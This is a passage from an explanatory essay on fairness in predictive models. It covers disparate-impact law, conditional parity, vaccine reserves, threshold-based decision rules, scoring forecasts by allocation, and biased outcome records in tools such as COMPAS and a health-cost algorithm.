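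The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to job performance. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device, including an algorithm, is whether it measures what the job requires.

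Title VII does not cover phone calls to patients, but the same steps work well for the outreach programme. The difference between selection rates of 60% and 20% prompts the inquiry. The department answers that a score of 0.6 means the same risk in both groups. Critics then point to the short questionnaire that would identify another 100 people in group B with a risk of 0.6. If the department adopts the questionnaire and calls these people, it reaches 30% of group B. The ratio between the two rates is still only one half, but the department now has a good explanation for the remaining gap.

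Opponents fear that employers will treat the warning threshold as a target. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers into such decisions. It called the EEOC's approach "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate".

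The Office of Legal Counsel would still allow statistics as evidence, but only of intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Burrows wants to use statistics to detect accidental barriers too, which is more useful for predictive models because they can pick up patterns that nobody chose. The worry about incentives is still serious, because adjusting the numbers is much cheaper than proving that a test works. Such proof is slow and expensive to produce, and the Guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the method.

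The rule's legal standing is now at risk. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the Guidelines from January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. Another National Law Review article reports that the EEOC's guidance on adverse impact in hiring algorithms is no longer on its website.

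Disparate-impact law itself remains in force. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, an analysis by the employment law firm Constangy, points out that only Congress or the Supreme Court can undo it. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims, and courts may keep using the Guidelines' methods after the EEOC drops them. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* identifies four states that have recently written disparate impact, the Guidelines or both into state law.

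Public health programmes that receive federal money come under a different part of the Act, Title VI. Congress never added disparate impact to it, and in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations, arguing that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination.

### Parity among comparable people

Much of the difficulty with parity comes from comparing groups that differ in ways everyone accepts as relevant. Conditional statistical parity compares only people who are alike in some legitimate factor L, such as age or clinical need. For every value l of that factor, the model must flag the same share of each group:

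P(S > t | L = l, A) = P(S > t | L = l, B)

Suppose 700 people in group A and 200 in group B are over 60. In both groups, the model flags 84% of the people over 60 and 4% of the younger ones. That comes to 588 + 12 = 600 people in group A and 168 + 32 = 200 in group B. The shares flagged are still 60% and 20%, but age accounts for the whole difference, and parity conditional on age holds exactly.

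For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programs and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, found that the gap disappeared, and reversed slightly, once they compared men and women who had applied to the same departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

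This clears the admissions committees, which could only consider the people who applied to them, but it clears the university only if the choice of department is a legitimate factor. Bickel and colleagues thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields, which would not show up in a comparison within departments.

Depending on the factor chosen, the criterion can be as strict as ordinary parity or impose no constraint at all. If the health department uses its own score as the measure of clinical need, its original rule passes automatically, because it calls everyone who scores 0.6 and nobody who scores 0.1. Age is a safer choice, since the department does not produce it and has an obvious medical reason to consider it. Income is harder to justify, because conditioning on it, like matching people on their symptoms, can hide the effects of poverty.

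### Reserved vaccine for disadvantaged areas

When COVID-19 vaccine was scarce, several American states set aside part of their supply for disadvantaged areas. California announced in March 2021 that it would direct 40% of its doses to the ZIP codes in the lowest quarter of the Healthy Places Index, which combines measures such as income, education, housing and transport. State officials said these ZIP codes had suffered about 40% of cases and deaths, while richer Californians were getting vaccinated at nearly twice the rate of poorer ones.

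Under strict parity, a quarter of the doses would have gone to these areas, because about a quarter of the population lived there. At 40%, they were due to receive twice as many doses per resident as the rest of the state. Their share matched their burden of disease rather than their population. If the health department allocated its calls the same way, group A would get two thirds of them, or about 533, because two thirds of the cases occur there. Group B would get about 267. The department would find about 447 cases, far more than under parity.

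California's rule also applied to ZIP codes rather than individuals. This avoided sorting residents by race, but it covered well-off people in poor ZIP codes and left out poor people elsewhere. The rule set a share of the vaccine supply, which could differ from the share of vaccinations that residents of those ZIP codes received. Earlier that year, people from better-off areas had used booking codes meant for black and Latino communities.

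The size of a reserve can also mislead because its effect depends on whether the reserved or the open places are filled first, a problem that the economists Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) analyse in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*. Suppose the health department reserved 300 of its 800 calls for group B. If it filled those first, they would go to the group's 200 people who score 0.6 and 100 who score 0.1, and all 500 open calls would go to group A. If it filled the open calls first, choosing at random among everyone who scores 0.6, about 125 would go to group B, and the reserve would bring the group's total to about 425.

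California tied the easing of business restrictions to the number of doses given in the prioritised areas, and reached its second target, four million doses, in early April 2021. In *California's COVID-19 Vaccine Equity Policy*, Hoover and colleagues (2024) compared these areas with others before and after the change. They found that vaccination rates in the prioritised areas rose by about 28%, and estimated that the policy prevented about 160,000 cases, 10,000 hospital admissions and 680 deaths there. Those areas still had a disproportionate share of all three. The estimates do not include infections among people elsewhere who waited longer for a dose, so they do not measure the policy's net effect on the state.

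## The case for judging decisions by their results

Hoover and colleagues judged California's vaccine policy by the infections, hospital admissions and deaths it prevented. Some researchers would judge every prediction-based decision the same way. They think an organisation should predict as accurately as it can and then do whatever brings people the most good. In their view, fairness does not require any statistic to be equal across groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this approach consequentialist and recommends it in place of criteria such as equal error rates and statistical parity.

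### The threshold rule

Suppose a person has a probability p of falling ill. If the person is going to fall ill, a call from the health department brings a benefit b. If not, the call is a false alarm with a cost c. A call does more good than harm on average if

p × b > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as

p > c/(b + c)

The right side is the threshold, which would be one half if a false alarm did as much harm as a found case did good. Suppose the department judges that a false alarm does half as much harm as a found case does good, so b = 1 and c = 0.5. The threshold is then 0.5/1.5, or one third, in both groups. The department makes the same 800 calls as before, finds 480 cases and raises 320 false alarms. Its net benefit is 480 − (0.5 × 320), which is equivalent to 320 found cases. Each call to someone who scores 0.6 gains 0.4 of a case on average, and each call to someone who scores 0.1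 would lose 0.35.

In practice, an unnecessary phone call probably does much less harm than that. If a false alarm were only a twentieth as bad as a found case is good, the threshold would be about 5% and the department should call everyone. It would miss nobody in either group, which would resolve group B's complaint without any fairness criterion.

Long derives the same rule from the values of all four possible outcomes. The benefit b is the difference a call makes to someone who will fall ill, and the cost c is the difference it makes to someone who will not. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* applies the rule to diabetes. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a blood test, doctors should test everyone whose risk is at least 2%. People with diabetes also bear the cost of the test, so b is 49 times c and the threshold is 1/50.

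Two people with the same risk stand to gain the same amount, so the best decision doesn't depend on their group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved this for pretrial detention. They defined the "immediate utility" of a rule as the violent crimes it prevents minus the cost of the detentions, and showed that a single risk threshold for all defendants maximises it. The best rules that equalise detention rates or false positive rates generally need a different threshold for each race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single threshold also treats people equally, because it holds everyone to the same standard.

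Supporters of the threshold rule still care about calibration, because the rule leads to bad decisions when the predicted probabilities are wrong. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a diabetes model that uses age and body mass index but not race. A predicted risk of 1.5% corresponds to an actual risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. A doctor who tested everyone with a predicted risk above 1.5% would test some white patients unnecessarily and miss some Asian patients who needed the test.

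Net benefit can also reveal a problem that a calibration audit misses. If the department gave everyone in group B the calibrated but uninformative score of 0.2, nobody in the group would reach the threshold of one third, and the net benefit would fall from 320 to 240. Net benefit can also be used to value better information. The questionnaire that identifies another 100 people in group B with a 60% risk would add 60 found cases and 40 false alarms, a gain of 40. The department should use it if asking the questions costs less than that gain is worth.

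### When an error costs one group more

The harms and benefits of a decision can differ from person to person. Long argues that a group may need its own threshold if the same mistake harms its members more, and sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for black defendants and their communities.

Suppose the scores in the outreach example measured the risk of reoffending. Suppose also that a needless detention does as much harm as a justified one does good in group B, and twice as much harm as a justified one does good in group A. The thresholds are then one half for group B and two thirds for group A, so a court would detain someone who scores 0.6 in group B but release someone with the same score in group A. The higher threshold lowers group A's false positive rate to 0%, compared with 10% in group B, but it isn't meant to equalise anything. The thresholds would differ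 even if the two groups had the same base rate.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to b. If detention did both twice as much harm and twice as much good in group A, the threshold would be one half in both groups.

Deciding whose harms to count is harder. Detention can harm a defendant's family and neighbours, while release can put other people at risk. If the court counts the effects on families, it might more readily detain people whom nobody would miss. Long mentions several ways to avoid this but does not choose between them. For instance, a court could count only the effects on the defendant, or it could also count the effects on other members of the defendant's group, but on no one else.

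### Help and restriction

Epidemic forecasts can lead to very different actions. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (2025) notes that COVID-19 forecasts informed both resource allocation and social distancing policies. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, cite a team that used predictive models both to plan where to treat patients and to inform local guidelines on masks, travel and dining.

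Suppose the figures in the outreach example described districts instead of people. Regions A and B have 1,000 districts each, and the outcome is a surge in infections. The state could send extra hospital beds to the flagged districts or close their restaurants.

| What a flag brings | The error people complain about | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra beds | A surge comes but no beds do | 40 of 400 districts (10%) | 80 of 200 districts (40%) |
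| Closures | Restaurants close but no surge comes | 240 of 600 districts (40%) | 80 of 800 districts (10%) |

The forecasts are identical, but region B has the stronger complaint about beds and region A has the stronger complaint about closures. Equalising only false positive rates, or only false negative rates, would address just one of these complaints.

The action also changes which districts the state should flag. If the harm from sending beds where they are not needed is a fifth of the benefit from sending them where they are, the threshold is one sixth, and the state should send beds to every district that scores 0.6. If the harm from a needless closure is twice the benefit of a timely one, the threshold is two thirds, and the state should not close any district. Both regions would then have the same error rates, because every surge would go unflagged and no district would close needlessly.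 An auditor who has the forecasts but does not know the action therefore cannot calculate the relevant error rates.

The contrast between help and restriction is less clear in practice, because closures also protect people. Residents of region B could complain that the state left them exposed to a surge, and an outbreak there could spread to region A. Closures can also prevent the predicted surge, so a successful closure can look like a false alarm in the records. Officials would have to compare what happened under a closure with what would have happened without it.

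### When supplies are short

The threshold c/(b + c) is enough to decide whom to call only if the department can call everyone above it. If the department has too few calls for that, it has to choose among people who would all benefit. It should start with those who would gain most and continue until the calls run out.

With 500 calls, the department should choose only from the 800 people who score 0.6. It will find 300 cases whichever of them it calls, so it can divide the calls between the groups in several ways.

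| Division of 500 calls | Calls to A and B | Cases found | Missed in A | Missed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 800 | 375 and 125 | 300 | 44% | 63% |
| Equal false negative rates | 333 and 167 | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| Group B first | 300 and 200 | 300 | 55% | 40% |

Equalizing false negative rates here does not reduce the number of cases found. It does mean that people with the same score are treated differently, since someone who scores 0.6 has a 56% chance of a call in group A and an 83% chance in group B. Real scores rarely have so many ties, but if many people have nearly the same score, choosing among them on other grounds misses few additional cases.

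When supplies such as hospital beds are divided among states, moving one bed from one state to another hurts the first state only if it would have needed that bed, and helps the second only if it would otherwise have run short. The move therefore reduces expected unmet need whenever the second state is more likely to run short. The best division makes the forecast probability of running short the same in every state.

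### Scoring forecasts by unmet need

Gerding and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test of forecasts. They work out how a health agency would divide a fixed supply if it relied entirely on a particular forecast. Once the actual need is known, they count how much of it this division would have left unmet and subtract the amount that would have remained unmet even with perfect foresight. The result is the forecast's allocation score, and lower is better.

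In their example, a forecast predicts an average need of 1 unit in one place and 4 in another. With 10 units to share, the best division under the forecast is 2 and 8. The actual need turns out to be 1 and 10, so the second place is two units short while the first has one left over. Perfect foresight would have left only one unit of need unmet, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A forecast of twice as much need in both places would lead to the same division and get the same score. The allocation score therefore rewards getting the proportions between places right, even if the overall level is wrong.

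Gerding and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 50 US states and Washington, DC, during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They imagined an agency with 15,000 units of some medical resource and assumed that each patient admitted on a given day needed one. The 14-day-ahead forecasts came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many research teams. The table compares some results for 3 January 2022, when hospitals admitted 19,581 patients. The last column gives the weighted interval score, a standard measure of forecast error for which lower is also better.

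| Method | Avoidable unmet need | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
| Supplies in proportion to population | 865 | – |
| Hub's combined forecast | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |

JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer than CU-select's to the actual number of admissions in many states, but allocating supplies by them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select predicted too few admissions overall but was more accurate about how they would be distributed across states. An agency dividing up supplies should have preferred CU-select that week. A governor who planned to close restaurants once admissions passed a certain level might have done better with JHUAPL-Bucky.

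Differences this large were not typical of the whole period. Across 13 weeks, the models ranked broadly similarly on forecast error and avoidable unmet need, although the forecast with the lowest error came only fourth on unmet need. The choice of forecast also affected unmet need much less when resources were plentiful.

The Hub's combined forecast had the best average allocation score over those weeks, at 389. Dividing supplies by population came second, at 464, ahead of every individual team's model. That method gives each state the same supplies per resident, which is the closest counterpart to statistical parity among states. Someone who cares only about results could therefore have good reason to choose parity when the available forecasts are too inaccurate to improve on it.

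### Who gets the benefit

Total unmet need does not show who benefits. Suppose there were only 5 units to share in the two-place example, where the actual need was 1 and 10. Giving 1 unit to the first place and 4 to the second leaves 6 units of need unmet, and so does giving all 5 to the second. The two divisions get the same allocation score, although the first place gets everything it needs in one and nothing in the other. Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not directly account for fairness or equity.

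One amendment, which philosophers call prioritarianism, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Long allows for it in setting thresholds. If group B were worse off, even a slight extra weight would lead the department to choose the last row of the table for 500 calls, which puts group B first. A larger weight could justify finding fewer cases overall. If only found cases count, moving a call from someone in group A who scores 0.6 to someone in group B who scores 0.1 is worthwhile only if a case in group B counts more than six times as much as one in group A. Strict parity with 800 calls required 200 such moves, so its supporters would need a weight of at least six or some other reason for parity.

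Giving extra weight to the worse off may change nothing if there are enough calls for everyone who would benefit. A false alarm wastes the time of the person who gets the call, so the weight applies to both b and c, and the threshold stays the same. The weight lowers the threshold only if the burden of a false alarm falls on someone else, such as the department. Giving priority to the worse off also does not necessarily favour the group with more missed cases. If group A is the poorer group, the extra weight goes to people who already get three quarters of the calls.

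It is still unclear how much this amendment reduces effectiveness in public health. *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling* (2025) builds ethical values into the objective of a simple vaccination model. In the case studied, small changes in the values' weights could abruptly change which strategy was best, though according to the paper, this is not expected in general. *A Multi-echelon Demand-driven Supply Chain Model for Proactive Optimal Control of Epidemics* (2025) finds that considering equity can make vaccination more effective when officials plan one period at a time. When vaccine was scarce and infections were high, its equitable allocations approached equal amounts per person. Equity and effectiveness may therefore conflict less for infectious diseases than for other conditions, although both results come from models, not real programmes.

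### Putting a price on errors

Somebody has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, because individual harms are hard to estimate. They also leave out long-term effects. Some considerations may not fit on a single scale. Detaining someone who would not have reoffended may violate that person's rights as well as harm them, and Long leaves open how to weigh the two.

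Supporters can reply that every threshold implies a weighting of false alarms against found cases, whether or not anyone states it. A department that flags people above 0.5 is acting as if a false alarm does exactly as much harm as a found case does good. A rough weighting is also often enough. In the outreach example, the department should make the same 800 calls if the harm of a false alarm is anywhere between one ninth and one and a half times the benefit of a found case. With finer scores, more decisions would depend on the exact weighting.

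When people disagree about the aims, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* recommends stating the trade-offs and borrowing methods from democratic policymaking. It cites a survey that asked a diverse sample of Americans how to balance competing aims in programmes that use algorithms to allocate government benefits. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) similarly proposes comparing simulated epidemic policies on health, social and economic costs, and equity. People who disagree about how much each measure matters can then still discard any policy that does worse than another on every measure.

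*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses the same reasoning against formal fairness criteria. It simulates a million applicants to a college that has places for a quarter of them. Under each of five criteria, the college admitted a class that was both less prepared and less diverse than one it could have admitted otherwise. The argument is strong because it applies to anyone who values preparation and diversity, whatever weight they give each. But the five criteria concern what would have happened in other circumstances, for example if an applicant had been of another race. A college can sometimes satisfy ordinary statistical parity or equal false positive rates without doing worse on both aims.

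### Forecasts with many users

People who build a model often do not know how others will use it. Gerding and colleagues searched the literature on epidemic forecasting for explicit connections between how researchers evaluated a forecast and how officials used it, and found none. The Forecast Hub served many users at once, and some only wanted to keep the public informed. It may be impossible to write down the costs and benefits for that aim.

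Evaluators can score forecasts for several specific uses, as Gerding and colleagues recommend, and let users look up the one closest to their own. Scoring by use can also reveal that a model predicts the wrong thing. *Predictive Modeling for Public Health* (Ray, 2021) gives the example of an agency distributing scarce oxygen to hospitals. Even accurate forecasts of weekly cases are not directly relevant to that decision, because most people who test positive never need oxygen.

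Forecasters who don't know how their forecasts will be used can at least publish well-calibrated probabilities, and each user can then apply a suitable threshold. They cannot equalise error rates in advance, because those depend on the thresholds that users choose.

### Statistics mistaken for fairness

Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, criticise researchers for treating statistical criteria as fairness itself. The impossibility theorems show that certain statistics cannot all be equal, and calling this the impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Comparisons between groups also leave out what people are owed regardless of how others fare. COMPAS was often wrong about both black and white defendants, and equalising its error rates would not have made those errors acceptable.

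Net benefit avoids this last problem, since an error counts against a model whichever group it affects. But Green and Hu also warn that measurable aims tend to crowd out unmeasurable ones. Judges are supposed to consider deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment in sentencing, as well as preventing further crimes. Only the risk of further crimes comes with a score, so judges may give it more weight than lawmakers intended, without any public debate.

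The same could happen with a net benefit of 320 found cases. Some people in group A might feel that the health department had singled them out, and avoid its clinics afterwards. The department should count that harm against the benefit of a call, but it would only find out about the harm by asking them.

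## Whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted

The health department can calculate a net benefit of 320 found cases only if it knows who fell ill. It also needs to know this to check any of the main fairness criteria except statistical parity. But the department's files show who received a diagnosis, just as court files show whom the police arrested. If doctors diagnose one group less reliably than another, some of the difference in recorded base rates comes from how illness was recorded.

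### A third of the cases missing

Suppose the records for group A are complete, but a third of the people in group B who fall ill are never diagnosed, whatever their score. Group B then has 300 cases but only 200 on record, so its recorded base rate is 20% when the true rate is 30%.

The department built its model from these files, so the scores match the recorded rates of illness exactly and a calibration audit would show no error. In fact, 90% of the people in group B who score 0.6 fall ill, compared with 60% in group A. In group B, 15% of those who score 0.1 also fall ill, so both scores are a third below that group's true risk.

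The true positive predictive value in group B is therefore 90%, not 60%, and predictive parity fails. Eighty people who got a call are recorded as having stayed well, but 60 of them were ill without a diagnosis. Only 20 of the 700 people who actually stayed well got a call, so the false positive rate is 2.9%, not the recorded 10%.

The false negative rate is still 40%, because it is calculated only from cases. The department missed 120 of the 300 real cases and 80 of the 200 in its files. The files omit a third of all cases and a third of the missed ones, so the ratio is unchanged. The other measures also include people who stay well, and the files wrongly place every undiagnosed case in that group.

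Under-recording is rarely this even. People with obvious symptoms probably get both higher scores and more diagnoses, so undiagnosed cases may be concentrated among people with low scores. The table keeps the number of missing cases at 100 and changes only their scores.

| Group B | In the files | Missing cases spread evenly | All missing cases score 0.1 | 80 missing cases score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
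| Ill among those who score 0.6 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| Ill among those who score 0.1 | 10% | 15% | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2.9% | 11.4% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 60% | 33% |

The last column is the opposite extreme, since only 80 people who score 0.6 have no diagnosis. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the general rule. The actual false negative rate is higher than the recorded one if the model flags a smaller share of hidden cases than of recorded cases (60% here). The actual false positive rate is higher than the recorded one only if the share of hidden cases the model flags is below the recorded false positive rate (10% here).

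Bad records do harm in training as well as auditing. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) finds that wrong outcomes for a disadvantaged group make a model much more unfair than having too few members of that group in the training data. An audit against the same records can then hide the unfairness, which *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls the "biased ruler effect". In its tests on face photographs, corrupting more of the training labels reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0.

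### Is the difference in base rates real?

Under-recording could explain most of the gap between the two groups' base rates in the outreach example, but not all of it if doctors miss the same share of group B's cases at every score. Suppose both groups fall ill equally often and doctors miss half the cases in group B. If they missed half at each score, there would be 240 cases among the 200 people who score 0.6, which is impossible. They could miss at most 40% at every score, which would put group B's true base rate at 33%, still below group A's. *How to be fair?* (2024) works out conditions of this kind for data in general. Meeting such conditions shows only that equal base rates are possible. In this example, the true base rates could still be equal if doctors miss a larger share of cases at some scores than at others.

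Whether arrest records can be trusted as a measure of crime seems to depend on the offence. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. But surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, while black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

Fogliato and colleagues tested the argument that COMPAS's unequal error rates are merely a by-product of unequal base rates. They assumed that enough white reoffenders had escaped arrest to make the true reoffending rates equal, which requires these hidden reoffenders to make up 12% of white defendants. For most ways of dividing them between high and low scores, the disparities in error rates grew.

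If white defendants in ProPublica's data truly reoffended as often as black defendants, but some of their reoffending went unrecorded, ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS would be stronger and Northpointe's defence would fail. Assuming COMPAS flagged unrecorded white reoffenders as often as recorded ones, the false negative rate for white defendants would stay at 48%. Their false positive rate would fall from 23.5% to about 16%, compared with 44.8% for black defendants, and their positive predictive value would rise from 59% to 77%, compared with 63% for black defendants.

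The evidence for calibration is also fragile. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS would fail a standard significance test for calibration if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without it being recorded. Unrecorded reoffenders affect the result most at that score, because the gap between the races was already widest there. When the researchers limited unrecorded reoffenders at each score to a tenth of the recorded number, COMPAS would fail with 30.

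Hidden cases can also make a model look worse than it is. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overstate the risk of white offenders. The score would be calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. These calculations assume that the police arrest nobody wrongly and that the records for black defendants are complete. The researchers call these assumptions implausible simplifications. The calculations measure how much error in the records a finding can withstand, but not how much error there is.

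### Health spending in place of health need

An accurate record can still measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, on the assumption that patients with high costs were the ones who needed help.

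The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their later costs, diagnoses and test results. The algorithm was close to calibrated on costs. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients had costs of $4,995.

The score was badly miscalibrated for health. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile, and at that cutoff Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measures are a useful check because a count of diagnoses could be too low for people who see doctors less often.

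The two results are consistent because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including barriers such as transport, work and child care, patients' distrust, and discrimination by doctors. Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more, so using cost as the outcome concealed most of the difference in need.

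To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used conditions the hospital recorded after the algorithm made its predictions. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted, and these give a better idea of what was feasible.

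| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, and that group also accounted for more of the illness. Doctors could decide whether to enrol patients above the 55th percentile, but their judgement raised the Black share much less. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

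The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, reports that the researchers later offered other developers free help.

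The same problem affects how the US government pays the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans. Payments are based on predicted spending, so a plan receives less for patients from groups that have had less care. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a study of 4.3 million Medicare beneficiaries that tested ways to raise payments for such groups to "fair spending" targets. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* concludes that raising these payments does not have to reduce the payment formula's overall accuracy.

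A federal rule from May 2024, section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), requires health care organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar inputs, and to reduce any risk of discrimination from them. The cost algorithm would apparently have been covered only because it used age and sex, since its developers had left out race. In July 2026, however, the federal Department of Health and Human Services ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations (HHS, 2026). That removes one source of pressure to look for unintended mistakes like the cost algorithm's.

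### Under-tested places

COVID-19 case counts depended on who could get a test. Tsai, Arik and colleagues (2022) cite evidence in *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting* that Black and Hispanic communities had substantially less access to tests than white communities throughout the pandemic. Rural areas also tested less, according to Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*.

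Records of race were also unreliable. Some medical staff recorded patients' race without asking them, and many records omitted it. Abrar and colleagues cite federal figures showing that death certificates understated COVID-19 deaths by 33% among American Indians and Alaska Natives, and by 3% among Hispanic people and among Asians and Pacific Islanders. Recording the wrong race distorts comparisons between groups but doesn't change a county's total. Missing tests do more damage to county forecasts because they lower that total.

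Tsai and colleagues warn that under-testing can perpetuate itself. A community with few tests reports few cases, so a model forecasts few, and officials send resources elsewhere. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 infections a week, but one has enough tests to find 400 of them and the other only 200. A model that predicts reported cases perfectly will forecast 400 and 200. If the state distributes tests in proportion to the forecasts, the first county will keep getting twice as many tests and reporting twice as many cases, and the forecasts will look perfect every week. If the state sends tests only to counties with forecasts above 300, the second county will get none and fall further behind.

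Tsai and colleagues warn of this danger but do not measure how often it happened. Their model also predicted hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths, and they recommend giving deaths more weight in training because deaths are harder to miss. However, deaths are less useful for acting early because they come well after infection.

Under-testing matters less for some decisions if it is equally severe everywhere. A state could then still divide a fixed supply correctly among its counties, because the division depends only on the proportions between them.

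### Retraining on corrected case counts

Researchers have tried to estimate the true number of infections from other data. In *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods*, Smolyak, Abrar and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on such estimates makes county forecasts fairer. They adapted two published correction methods to American counties.

**The trend correction** uses a statistical model to infer from reported cases and deaths how infections rose and fell, allowing the share of infections detected to change over time. It estimates the trend but not the absolute number of infections. Smolyak and colleagues applied it to 1,933 counties from March to November 2020.

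**The fatality correction** works backwards from deaths. It takes the share of known cases who died in South Korea, where testing was widespread, and adjusts it for the age of a county's population:

corrected cases = later deaths / (age adjustment × South Korean fatality rate)

For example, 10 deaths imply 800 cases if the fatality rate is 1% and the age adjustment is 1.25. The method suits a single early wave, so the researchers used it for 226 counties from 7 April to 22 May 2020 and for 515 counties from 24 April to 15 June.

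For each county, they trained one simple model on official cases and another on corrected cases. Both models predicted future cases from case counts on three recent days. They measured errors with pinball loss, the standard measure for forecasts given as quantiles. They also calculated an Accuracy Equality Ratio, which divides the average loss in, for example, majority-Black counties by the average loss in majority-white counties. A ratio above 1 means larger errors in the majority-Black counties. The table shows which differences from majority-white counties were statistically significant.

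| Counties | Trend correction | Fatality correction, from 7 April | Fatality correction, from 24 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority Black | Gap disappeared at 1 week, remained at 2 to 4 weeks | No gap before or after | Gap before and after, and the ratio rose |
| Majority Hispanic | New gap at 1 and 2 weeks | New gap at 2 weeks, with smaller errors than in white counties | No gap before or after |
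| No majority group | Gap disappeared at 1 to 3 weeks, remained at 4 | No gap before or after | New gap at 2 weeks |

Smolyak and colleagues conclude that the trend correction generally maintained or improved fairness, while the fatality correction often reduced it. The evidence for the fatality correction is limited because the earlier period included only 11 majority-Black and 8 majority-Hispanic counties.

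The researchers scored each model against the kind of data it was trained on, official case counts for one and corrected counts for the other, so the ratios cannot show which model came closer to the true number of infections. Before the trend correction, errors were smaller in majority-Black counties than in majority-white ones. That could mean that epidemics in majority-Black counties were easier to predict, or that missing cases there made the errors look small. For example, a forecast that is 20% too high is off by 80 cases in a county that reports 400, but by only 40 in one that reports 200.

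The fatality correction has the same problem in reverse. It raised case numbers almost everywhere, and the losses rose with them. It also assumes that age is the only reason infected people die more often in one county than another. If residents of a poor county die more often because they get worse care, the method will wrongly attribute some of those extra deaths to extra infections.

### Acting on doubtful records

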